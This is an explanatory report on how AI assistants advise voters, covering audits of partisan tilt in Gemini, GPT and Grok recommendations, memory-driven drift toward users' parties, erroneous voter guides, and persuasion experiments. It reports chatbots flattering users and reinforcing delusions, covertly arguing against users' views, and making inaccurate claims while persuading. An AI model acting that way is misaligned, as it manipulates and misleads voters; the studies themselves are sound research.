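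Gemini chose the same party as the expert-based proximity model for just under 70% of voters. That compares well with the 43% agreement between StemWijzer and Kieskompas in 2006, although three issues and seven parties leave less room for disagreement than a long questionnaire does. Disagreeing with one benchmark for about 30% of voters does not by itself make an assistant worse than a VAA.

The direction of the disagreement is more worrying. The AfD received 29% of Gemini's recommendations but only 19% of the model's, mainly at the expense of other parties on the right. If the two had differed only over near-ties, the differences should have helped a party about as often as they hurt it. Most of the other mismatches also stayed on the same side of politics as the model's choice. For example, Gemini recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the voters whom the model had matched with Die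 Linke. The main exception was a sizeable group whom the model had matched with the SPD and Gemini sent to the centre-right CDU/CSU.

In a second run, Gemini recommended the same party to 85% of the voters, so about one in seven would have received different advice by asking again. But each party's total share was practically identical. Chance alone also doesn't explain the misses. In the first run, Gemini failed to recommend the best-matching party to 32% of voters. Even if all 15% whose recommendation changed were in this group, at least 17% of all voters were given the same party both times when another matched them better.

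Atkinson and Saproza also checked whether following the advice would have raised voters' congruence with their party on the three issues.

| Compared with the party the voter chose | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Gemini's choice was closer | just over 50% |
| Gemini chose the same party | just over a third |
| Gemini's choice was further away | just over 12% |

The average gain was about the same as moving 1.5 points closer to one's party, on the 11-point scale, on an issue of the highest importance. The gain was 43% larger for people with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. These groups gained more because their own votes had been further from their views, not because Gemini gave them better advice. It missed the best match about equally often and by similar amounts whatever a voter's interest or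 education.

These gains are easy to overstate. The expert-based model always picks the closest party, so it can never reduce a voter's congruence, and any method that roughly imitates it will beat real votes on the same three issues. If a voter preferred the SPD because of pensions, or because she distrusted another party's leader, it would count as a gain if Gemini moved her to a party closer on climate and immigration. Gemini's departures from the model's choices are more informative about influence than its gains over real votes.

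The set-up also differs from ordinary use. Voters do not enter their views as numbers or ask on behalf of 20 people at once. Gemini had to name exactly one party and could not ask a question, offer two options or decline. It is also unclear whether Gemini saw the voters' reported votes. Atkinson and Saproza list the reported vote among the columns they kept before uploading the tables, but also state that the model received only preferences and priorities. If the votes were included, Gemini apparently made little use of them, since its choice differed from the reported vote for almost two-thirds of the voters.

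### Possible causes of the tilt

Atkinson and Saproza suggest several explanations for Gemini's preference for the AfD besides the party's prominence in the training data. Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. For example, if it rates the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, it will recommend the AfD to voters who want tight restrictions. It may also apply its own weights to the issues, or follow a directional rule, which favors parties that take strong stands on the voter's side of an issue.

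Joost van der Burgt, who managed the Dutch project, gave a similar explanation. He told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model produces statistically likely text, so a prominent party on the voter's side of politics is a "safe choice". He added that assistants can fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues.

Several causes are probably at work, since no single explanation fits every party. Fame accounts for the results for the AfD and the PVV and for the absence of Tisza, but not for those of JA21, a young right-wing Dutch party that the assistants recommended surprisingly often despite its relatively little media coverage. It also doesn't explain why they neglected the CDA, which led Dutch governments for decades. A directional rule could explain the results for both JA21 and the AfD. But it should also have helped Die Linke, which takes strong positions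 on social spending and immigration, and Gemini recommended Die Linke less often than the model did.

Further tests could separate these explanations without access to the company's files. A researcher could ask Gemini to place each party on the three scales and put those positions into the proximity model. If the AfD's share rose from a fifth to almost 30%, wrong party positions would explain the tilt. She could also give Gemini the correct positions and replace the parties' names with letters. If the tilt disappeared, it must have come from Gemini's associations with the names or from errors in what it had learned about the parties. If the tilt remained, the matching rule would be the likely cause.

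If the tilt comes from wrong party positions, a company could fix it by connecting the assistant to a reliable database of party answers. The database would not help if the assistant has the right positions but matches voters to them badly.

### How accurately assistants state party positions

Wrong party positions are a realistic explanation, because German studies have found many of them. According to Atkinson and Saproza, *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner et al., 2025) found that general-purpose models struggle to place German parties correctly, judged by the parties' own answers to the Wahl-O-Mat.

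Even chatbots built for elections, which should do better, gave answers that differed from the parties' own in the test by Dormuth and colleagues. Germany's Wahl.Chat differed in a quarter of cases, and a second election chatbot differed in more than half. Michel Schimpf, who launched Wahl.Chat with a team of researchers, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that it relies on party manifestos and tells the user when a manifesto contains no answer.

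Some of these differences may not be mistakes, because a manifesto can be vague where the Wahl-O-Mat forces a party to choose. "Neutral" might then be a fair reading of the text even though the party answered "agree". Opposite answers are harder to defend. Wahl.Chat gave them about 5.5% of the time, or about two per party on a 38-statement questionnaire, which is enough to change the order of two close parties.

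Local elections are even harder for assistants, because less text exists about local parties. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that AI voting tools were misleading voters in some towns, partly by showing parties that did not exist. The reports mainly concerned the website keus.nl. Its creator took it offline and called it an interesting experiment that still had too many flaws, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026). The site ran on Anthropic's Claude, and the minister warned in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, that such tools remain unreliable even under very strict instructions.

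The Dutch authority ran another test for those elections, with five assistants including Claude. According to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a summary by the software company Beeble, less than 1% of the recommendations named a specific local party. Local parties often win a large share of the vote in Dutch towns, and the assistants would have sent almost all of these parties' potential supporters to a national party. This tilt favours parties with a national profile, whether they are left or right, so a test that only compares left with right would miss it.

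### Asking a model for its own opinions

In many studies of political bias, researchers ask a model whether it agrees with a list of political statements, without giving it a voter profile, and then work out which party its answers resemble. Dormuth and colleagues did this with the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat. On average, the models' answers matched the positions of left-wing parties on more than 75% of the statements, centre-right parties on less than half, and right-wing parties on around 30%.

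Gemini recommended the AfD too often, even though those figures show models giving left-leaning answers. Both findings can be true because answering political questions and advising a voter are different tasks. A model's own answer about the minimum wage probably depends largely on the training that shaped its tone and values. To advise a voter, the model has to identify the parties' positions and match them to that voter's views. A model with left-leaning answers can still recommend a right-wing party to a voter who wants less immigration, and it may recommend the wrong one.

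In a third kind of test, the model guesses how someone voted. Atkinson and Saproza describe a study in which von der Heyde and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 people's social background, left-right position and party loyalty, and asked it to predict their votes in the 2017 German election. The model overestimated support for the Greens and Die Linke.

| Question put to the model | Study | Parties it favoured |
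|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with this statement? | Dormuth and colleagues | Left-wing parties |
| How did this person vote? | von der Heyde and colleagues | Greens and Die Linke |
| Who should this person vote for? | Atkinson and Saproza | AfD |

The measured bias thus seems to depend on how the models are tested, although these studies also used different models, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. To isolate the effect of the question, a researcher would have to ask the same model all three questions on the same day. The answer format can also matter. A model that must choose between "agree" and "disagree" will show a lean that would not appear if it could decline to answer, as DeepSeek did when Dormuth and colleagues asked for its views.

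The relevant test for estimating how voting advice might shift votes is the one in which researchers ask the assistant for a recommendation, as a voter would. Opinion tests are more useful for studying conversations about a single issue, such as whether rent controls work, in which an assistant could affect someone's views without naming a party.

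## Testing the answers that real users receive

Voters ask for advice in an app or on a website, but researchers usually test models through a developer interface, which lets a program send thousands of questions and store the replies. This method is quick and cheap, and it lets researchers control the settings. It also leaves out much of what the company adds to the public version, such as standing instructions, parts of the search system and what the assistant remembers about the user. A test can therefore produce recommendations that no user of the app would get.

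A test before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows how large the gap can be. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models who to vote for in 479 races, three times per race, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Named a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
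| Named a Republican | 29 | 952 |

GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok chose the Republican in 92%. Each model usually chose the same party even where that party was likely to lose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

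Yet the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI said the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The figures may still matter for voters who use election chatbots that other firms have built on these models. Refusals also depend on wording. When NPR pushed five chatbots for advice, four produced lists of candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

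When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Convovo made both changes at once, so it's unclear from this test whether the missing search results or the added names caused the refusals.

### The same model in two places

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the developer interface with the public product, though not on elections. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each about subjects such as conspiracy theories, mania and pseudoscience, with another language model playing the user. Half the conversations tested ChatGPT-4o and half ChatGPT-5, split evenly between the ChatGPT website and the developer interface. OpenAI offers these developer versions specifically for evaluating how the models behave in ChatGPT, so the results should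 have been similar.

With ChatGPT-4o, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions was nearly twice as intense through the developer interface as on the website. With ChatGPT-5, it was more intense on the website, though the gap was smaller. Researchers therefore can't correct results from the developer interface by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The same developer version of ChatGPT-5 also changed over time. In mid-August 2025, it showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In early October, with the same 14 opening messages, the ratio had roughly reversed. The exact ratios are uncertain because each comes from only 14 conversations graded by a single AI judge, GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues also used temporary chats on the website, so their comparison doesn't capture the effects of memory.

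Public products also change during testing. CyberScoop reported that in February 2026, between two rounds of a study, Google's AI switched from written summaries to links for election questions in incognito mode. Testing the public product every day can show when such a change happened, but it still relies on researchers' accounts. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested five chatbot configurations with two prompts twice a day for 30 days before the midterms, using the companies' ordinary chat pages.

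### The Princeton field audit

A field audit records the answers real users get in their own accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes one that Princeton researchers ran from October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

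Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention. The researchers did not share this with ChatGPT, although it might have inferred some of it from earlier conversations. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions from their own ChatGPT accounts and recorded the replies. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. In a typical advice question, the user named the issue she cared about most, such as the cost of living, and asked who to vote for in her state's Senate race.

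The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received the four answers together, in random order, without being told which had used memory.

This paired design compares each person's answers with her own, so differences between users cannot pass for an effect of memory. Asking twice in each setting also shows how much the answers vary by chance. The researchers calculated

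memory effect = average gap between settings − average gap within a setting

Suppose one user's answers score −2 and −1 with memory, and 0 and 0 without it. Comparing each answer with memory to each answer without it gives gaps of 2, 2, 1 and 1 points, an average of 1.5. The two answers with memory differ by 1 point and the two without it by 0, an average of 0.5. The memory effect is the difference between these averages, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point. If memory made no difference, the effect would be close to zero.

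Across the audit, the memory effect was roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, or 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). The effect was larger for news questions than for other questions.

The memory effect shows only that answers changed, so the researchers also measured the direction. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. If the same standard deviation applies, that is about 0.08 points, far too little to notice in a typical answer. But large changes in a few answers could produce the same average. For example, one answer in 12 could have moved by a full point, or fewer than 3 in 100 could have moved from neutral to the end of the scale.

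In one example of such a large change, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, she got one rated −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate. In another example, a Republican in Ohio asked about prescription drug costs, and the rating moved from −1.5 to 0. That answer moved toward the user's party and became more balanced, so a shift toward the user does not always make an answer more partisan.

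The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, or about 0.3%. Both came with memory on, but with only two cases this would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Direct recommendations this rare could hardly have moved votes in this group, even if both had favoured the same party. Assistants named parties far more often in the European profile tests, but the researchers there gave them detailed policy views and asked for a choice or a ranking.

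### What the audit leaves open

The Princeton researchers call the analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change. With only 160 users, the estimated shift toward the user's party is imprecise. It was statistically significant only at the 5% level, so the true shift could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. People who let researchers send questions from their accounts may also differ from other users. The results cover one assistant in five states over four days.

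The researchers wrote the questions themselves and, unlike Convovo, did not demand a single name. A voter who insists might get a recommendation more often than 2 times in 576. The comparison may also understate personalisation, because a model can often still see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off.

The AI judges may also be biased. If a judge rates every answer half a point too far toward the Republicans, the error cancels out when the researchers subtract one answer's score from another's, but it remains in each individual score. The audit is therefore better evidence of how memory changes ChatGPT's answers than of whether ChatGPT favours one party overall. Using judges from two companies helps, but their training may have given them similar standards of neutrality.

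Human ratings would provide a check. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants who had used a study chatbot rated, on a four-point scale, how closely two political explanations matched their own views. Users know their own opinions better than a judge does, but they may rate an answer that agrees with them as fair. Ratings from supporters of both parties would therefore be most useful.

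### MIT's Election Observatory

The LLM Election Observatory, a public dashboard from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), follows more assistants for longer but without real users' accounts. Every few days, its team asks several AI systems a fixed set of questions on topics such as election certification, disputed policies, news coverage and predicted results. *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026) explains that the team also tracks how answers vary with the user's location, party and identity. The dashboard covers chatbots' sources too, according to MIT News' *What AI chatbots are saying about the midterms*.

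The project builds on the group's study of the 2024 presidential election, which collected more than 16 million responses from 12 models. According to MIT CSAIL, some models changed their answers a lot when the prompt contained a cue about the user, while others stayed stable. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, adds that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted during the campaign.

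In September, the researchers told Hsu that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy in 2026 (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). But Adam Berinsky, one of the project's leaders, said voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

The Princeton researchers cite the observatory as an audit that does not reflect how people use chatbots. A sentence such as "I am a Democrat" is a crude substitute for months of conversations about work, family and news. But because the observatory repeats its questions, it could detect a change of default mid-campaign, which a four-day audit would probably miss. Weekly tests of real accounts would reflect actual use and could also detect such changes, but they would require keeping volunteers for a whole campaign.

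### Keeping factual errors apart from slant

Many of the late-2026 tests checked whether chatbots got the facts right. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 guides. The chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district an address was in. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that had apparently used AI to produce their content.

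The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on how to vote. According to Bot Mutiny, 13.9% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface, which weakens the objection.

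These tests show that voters should check dates and candidate lists elsewhere, but they don't show which party, if any, the errors help. Wrong deadlines would favour one party only if they reached the other party's supporters more often, for example because the errors were concentrated in places where that party is strong. Researchers can test for a partisan effect by comparing error rates in Democratic and Republican areas, and by counting how often the guides leave out each party's candidates.

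Forum AI found that chatbots' election answers "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so more than half of all answers failed only on bias or source selection. The 90% figure does not separate the politically slanted answers from those that only cited poor sources.

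### How an answer can lean without a recommendation

Suppose a voter asks an assistant to compare two Senate candidates on health care. The answer describes Candidate A's plan in four sentences, including the expected savings. It then gives Candidate B's plan one sentence and quotes a critic. Every statement may be true, and the answer recommends nobody, but most readers would get a better impression of A. Researchers can count the features that produce this effect.

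| Feature | What to count | A fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Order of names | How often each candidate comes first | An even split, or the order in the question |
| Choice of issues | Share of the answer on each issue | The issues voters or both campaigns stress |
| Sources | How often the answer cites each site | The same question about the other candidate |
| Omissions | How many items from a fixed list appear | The same kinds of facts for both candidates |

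The order of names is the easiest feature to measure. If A comes first in 240 of 400 answers, the share is 60%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the assistant might be listing names alphabetically or following the order in the prompt. Asking the question again with the names reversed would test the second explanation.

Checking which issues an answer raises or omits takes more judgement. Before seeing any answers, a researcher can list the main facts about each candidate, such as important votes, central promises and serious criticisms. Two people then mark which facts each answer includes. The candidates' lists need not be the same length. If one candidate has a criminal conviction and the other does not, an answer that gives both the same number of criticisms may be slanted.

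The Post instead recorded which side's arguments chatbots presented. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions* reports that even Grok gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, although it leaned further right than the other chatbots tested. In Convovo's test, Grok overwhelmingly picked Republicans. The two tests may have used different versions and settings, but as in the German tests, a chatbot's lean on issues did not predict its recommendations.

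The sources an assistant uses can also introduce slant from outside the company. According to Bot Mutiny, when Convovo tested Grok with search on, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the results for 39% of answers. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who found that leading chatbots cite partisan websites and present those sites' talking points as neutral news.

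One person can gain a lot of influence this way. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the Post's findings about the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site controlled by one man. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. A citation does not prove that the answer adopted the site's slant. Researchers could test that by blocking the site, repeating the questions and comparing the answers.

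The Princeton team found no substantial differences in sources or tone between answers with and without memory. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The researchers conclude that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. An assistant could therefore pass a check of its sources and tone and still favour one side.

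### Confirming users or pushing them all one way

An assistant that leans toward each user's party has a different effect on an election from one that leans toward the same party for everyone. On the Princeton scale, where positive numbers favour Republicans, the average slant across users is

average slant = g + c × (R − D)

where g is the push that every user gets, c is the shift toward the user's own party, and R and D are the shares of users who support each party. Suppose 52% of users are Republicans and 48% are Democrats. With c at 0.08 points and no common push, the average slant is 0.08 × 0.04, or about 0.003 points. If the assistant instead pushed everyone 0.08 points toward the Republicans, the average would be 0.08, which is 25 times as large.

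Confirmation can still matter, because it may keep wavering supporters with their party or encourage them to vote. It also favours the party whose supporters use the assistant more. If 60% of users supported one party and 40% the other, the average slant in the example would rise to 0.016 points. Confirmation could also make voters less likely to hear good arguments from the other side. But telling each side what it already believes gives a company little control over who wins, and much less than pushing all users in the same direction would.

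The difference is greatest for undecided voters, who have no party preference for the assistant to confirm. They were also the most likely to follow a VAA's recommendation in the British experiment. An assistant may be more reserved with them. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers discussed abortion with Grok while posing as users with different political identities. Grok 4.3 took a position in 29% of its answers to strongly liberal users but only 7% of its answers to undecided ones. Answers that take no position could still favour one side in what they emphasise.

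The Princeton audit measured confirmation, and its design is poorly suited to measuring a push that moves users in the same direction. To measure that, researchers need a benchmark outside the assistant, such as a fixed list of facts about each candidate or a record of answers to the same questions from before a change in the default. They also need to test several assistants. The opposite tilts that Convovo found in GPT and Grok would partly cancel out if they reached voters, but a slanted website that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude all cite could push all their users in the same direction.

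## Measuring whether talking to an assistant changes votes

A slanted answer affects an election only if it changes what people do. Many experiments have tested whether talking to chatbots changes political views, but they put people in very different situations, and the largest effects come from the situation least like asking for voting advice.

A German voter who wants a higher minimum wage and less immigration might ask an assistant which party fits her views. She might only ask what the parties plan to do about rents, and get an answer that leans toward one of them. Or she might talk to a chatbot that someone has instructed to persuade her to support a particular party.

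Reach includes only people who ask for help choosing, so estimates of uptake should be based mainly on requests to be matched with a candidate or party. Requests for information are probably more common. Deliberate persuasion is likely to be rare in general assistants because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic discourage it, but a campaign could still build a persuasive chatbot on a company's model.

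### When a voter asks for a match

Semra Sevi, Donald Green, Yamil Velez and others built a VAA chatbot that discussed each user's own priorities and drew its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. They invited nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 with no party affiliation to try it in three experiments, the largest close to the 2024 election. Macdonald (2026), in a University of Toronto article about the research, reports that knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on the issues a user cared about and about 4 points on other issues. Party preference and voting intention hardly changed. The preprint, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), reports that users' ratings of the parties also hardly changed.

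Young people without a party should be among the easiest to move, so this result counts against a high uptake, but it doesn't show that uptake is zero. The chatbot was deliberately neutral and did not press anyone toward a party. Sevi also suspects that American polarisation put participants off aligning with either side, and plans to repeat the work in Canada. As with VAAs, shifts in opposite directions could also have cancelled out.

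*In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) reports three Dutch studies of a more modest combination, a VAA with a chatbot beside the statements. The researchers used a copy of StemWijzer and wrote the chatbot's answers in advance. In a laboratory study of 93 students, those with the chatbot gave fewer neutral or "no opinion" answers and felt better informed than those without it. But they scored no higher on a knowledge test and were no more likely to say they would vote. A second study, with a more varied group of 144 participants, largely repeated these results. In a third, with 159 people, ordinary clickable explanations did about as well as the chatbot.

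None of the three studies measured vote choice, but they do point to a way of influencing advice that a test of the matching alone would miss. Kamoen and colleagues always gave equal numbers of arguments for and against each statement, because the number of arguments could lead users toward an answer. An assistant that explained a minimum-wage rise with three objections and one argument in favour could change a user's answer. Even if it then matched her answers to the parties perfectly, it could recommend a different party than it would have after a balanced explanation.

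A German chatbot worked more like an AI assistant. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, gave 331 people a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o before the European election of June 2024. It answered free questions, then asked for views on ten statements and ranked the parties. Users reported that it made them reflect, but it did not necessarily change their opinions. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot measure an effect on votes. Only 39% of users answered all ten statements, although the researchers paid them, so most stopped before the final ranking.

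### When an answer leans without instructions to persuade

Soon after AI assistants became popular, Potter and colleagues asked in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) whether voters pick up a model's own political leaning, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

A larger and more recent experiment used models that had not been told to persuade. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals on a topic such as taxes, energy or voting rules, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, 44% of those who had discussed US political issues said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, counting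 movement in either direction.

That average overstates the models' influence, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, even when nothing has happened in between. The direction of the change is more informative. Opinions tended to move as they had in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, questioned experts and discussed the same proposals with each other. The group that talked about travel showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' influence was broadly beneficial, although the conversations, unlike the polls, did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

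The comparison between models matters most for concerns about who sets the defaults. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models changed opinions. If that holds more widely, moving a voter from one company's assistant to another's would make little difference to her views on policy. But the experiment spread its participants over 12 topics and six models, so only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. A moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups that small.

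*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) did find a push in one direction in an experiment with spoken conversations. People rated an issue on an 11-point scale from "not far enough" to "too far". A voice chatbot instructed to argue for "not far enough" moved them almost 1 point that way compared with a control group. A chatbot not instructed to take a side moved them 0.37 points in the same direction. A default can therefore shift opinion even if nobody at the company wants it to.

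The facts in an answer may account for most of its persuasive effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade but still let the model use facts and counterarguments, belief fell by about 12 points, and the effect was not detectably weaker than with the instruction. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it was much less effective. Conspiracy theories are a favourable case because the facts mostly support one side. On a question such as rent control, an assistant has to choose among true facts that support different sides, and its choice could determine which way the user's opinion shifts.

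### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the subject of the conversation, whereas real users choose their own and mostly ask about things other than politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when users choose the subject.

The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the covert persuasion. The third also used the chatbot without covert persuasion, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

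| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

If the groups were the same size, each had about 1,050 people, and the margin of error for the covert effect was at most 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect could therefore be zero, or as much as a third of the open conversation's effect. The comparison also favours the open conversation somewhat, because that conversation came last and its effect had less time to fade.

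The small covert effect has two possible explanations, with different implications for voting advice. The policy may seldom have come up. If covert arguments were as persuasive as the open conversation, an effect of 0.034 standard deviations would mean that only about one person in ten discussed the policy (0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 0.09). Alternatively, many people may have discussed it, but the covert arguments were weak. If half the participants discussed it, those who did would have moved by about 0.07 standard deviations on average, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

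If the first explanation is right, a voter who asks directly about an election could still be easy to influence, because she raised the subject herself, but she might not be if the second is right. Either way, a company would gain little by slipping political arguments into everyday conversations, so answers to direct questions about parties and candidates deserve more scrutiny than a model's general tone.

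### When someone tells the chatbot to persuade

The best evidence on votes for actual candidates comes from experiments in which chatbots deliberately tried to persuade people. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the US experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot was told to be positive, respectful and factual (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). The conversations lasted about six minutes (PsyPost, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*). Participants then said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

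| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Extra support, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, first round | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, first round | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

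These figures compare people whose chatbot supported a candidate with those whose chatbot supported the opponent, so they combine the effects of both chatbots. Suppose 45 of 100 people would vote for Harris without any conversation, 47 after a chatbot argues for her, and 44 after one argues for Trump. The table would show a gap of 3 points, which combines the 2 votes she gained from the first chatbot and the 1 she lost from the second.

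Uptake corresponds to those 2 votes. Lin and colleagues also compared each person's answers before and after the conversation, and found gains of 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. These gains are a better guide to uptake than the full gap, though part of the change could have other causes, since everyone in the comparison had a political conversation. The full gap is still the right measure of the influence held by someone who can choose which candidate an assistant supports.

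The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large as in the United States. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump and Harris long before, which would fit the finding that VAAs mainly move undecided voters.

The chatbots also affected whether people intended to vote. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher, on a 0-to-100 scale, than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. The effect was almost the same for Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rather than the pro-Trump one. Most of the effect came from people who had not been certain to vote. In Canada, the average effect on a candidate's own supporters was not significant, and in Poland the effect appeared only among Trzaskowski's supporters. Uptake does not include such effects on turnout. An assistant that encouraged one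 party's supporters more than another's could gain votes for that party without changing anyone's preference, although stated intentions to vote predict turnout poorly.

### What made the chatbots persuasive

According to research notes on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, forbidding the chatbot to use facts and evidence cut its effect on candidate preference by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland. Stopping it from personalising its arguments made no significant difference. OpenAI's ban on tailoring persuasion to a particular person may therefore prevent less influence than it seems to, because a chatbot can persuade people with facts that aren't tailored to them.

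According to Scimex, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy issues. People who talked with an AI moved about 13 points toward its side on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had a non-political chat. Champion debaters, who could prepare for weeks and earn cash bonuses, moved their partners 8.3 points, and ordinary people moved theirs 4.7. Of the AI's partners who had opposed its position, 48% ended up supporting it.

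The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The length of an assistant's answers, which most users would consider a matter of style, could therefore affect how persuasive it is. But the limit may have to be severe to make a difference. In *Just the Facts*, a model that wrote half as much was not detectably less persuasive, but it still wrote almost 600 words per conversation.

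Models also differ in how persuasive they are when given the same instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The issues were eligibility of illegal immigrants for in-state college tuition and a $15 minimum wage. In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for the tuition proposal by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4 raised it by 22 points and Grok 4 by 19. Across both experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The chatbots had more time with each person than the video did, so some of their lead may come from longer attention rather than better arguments.

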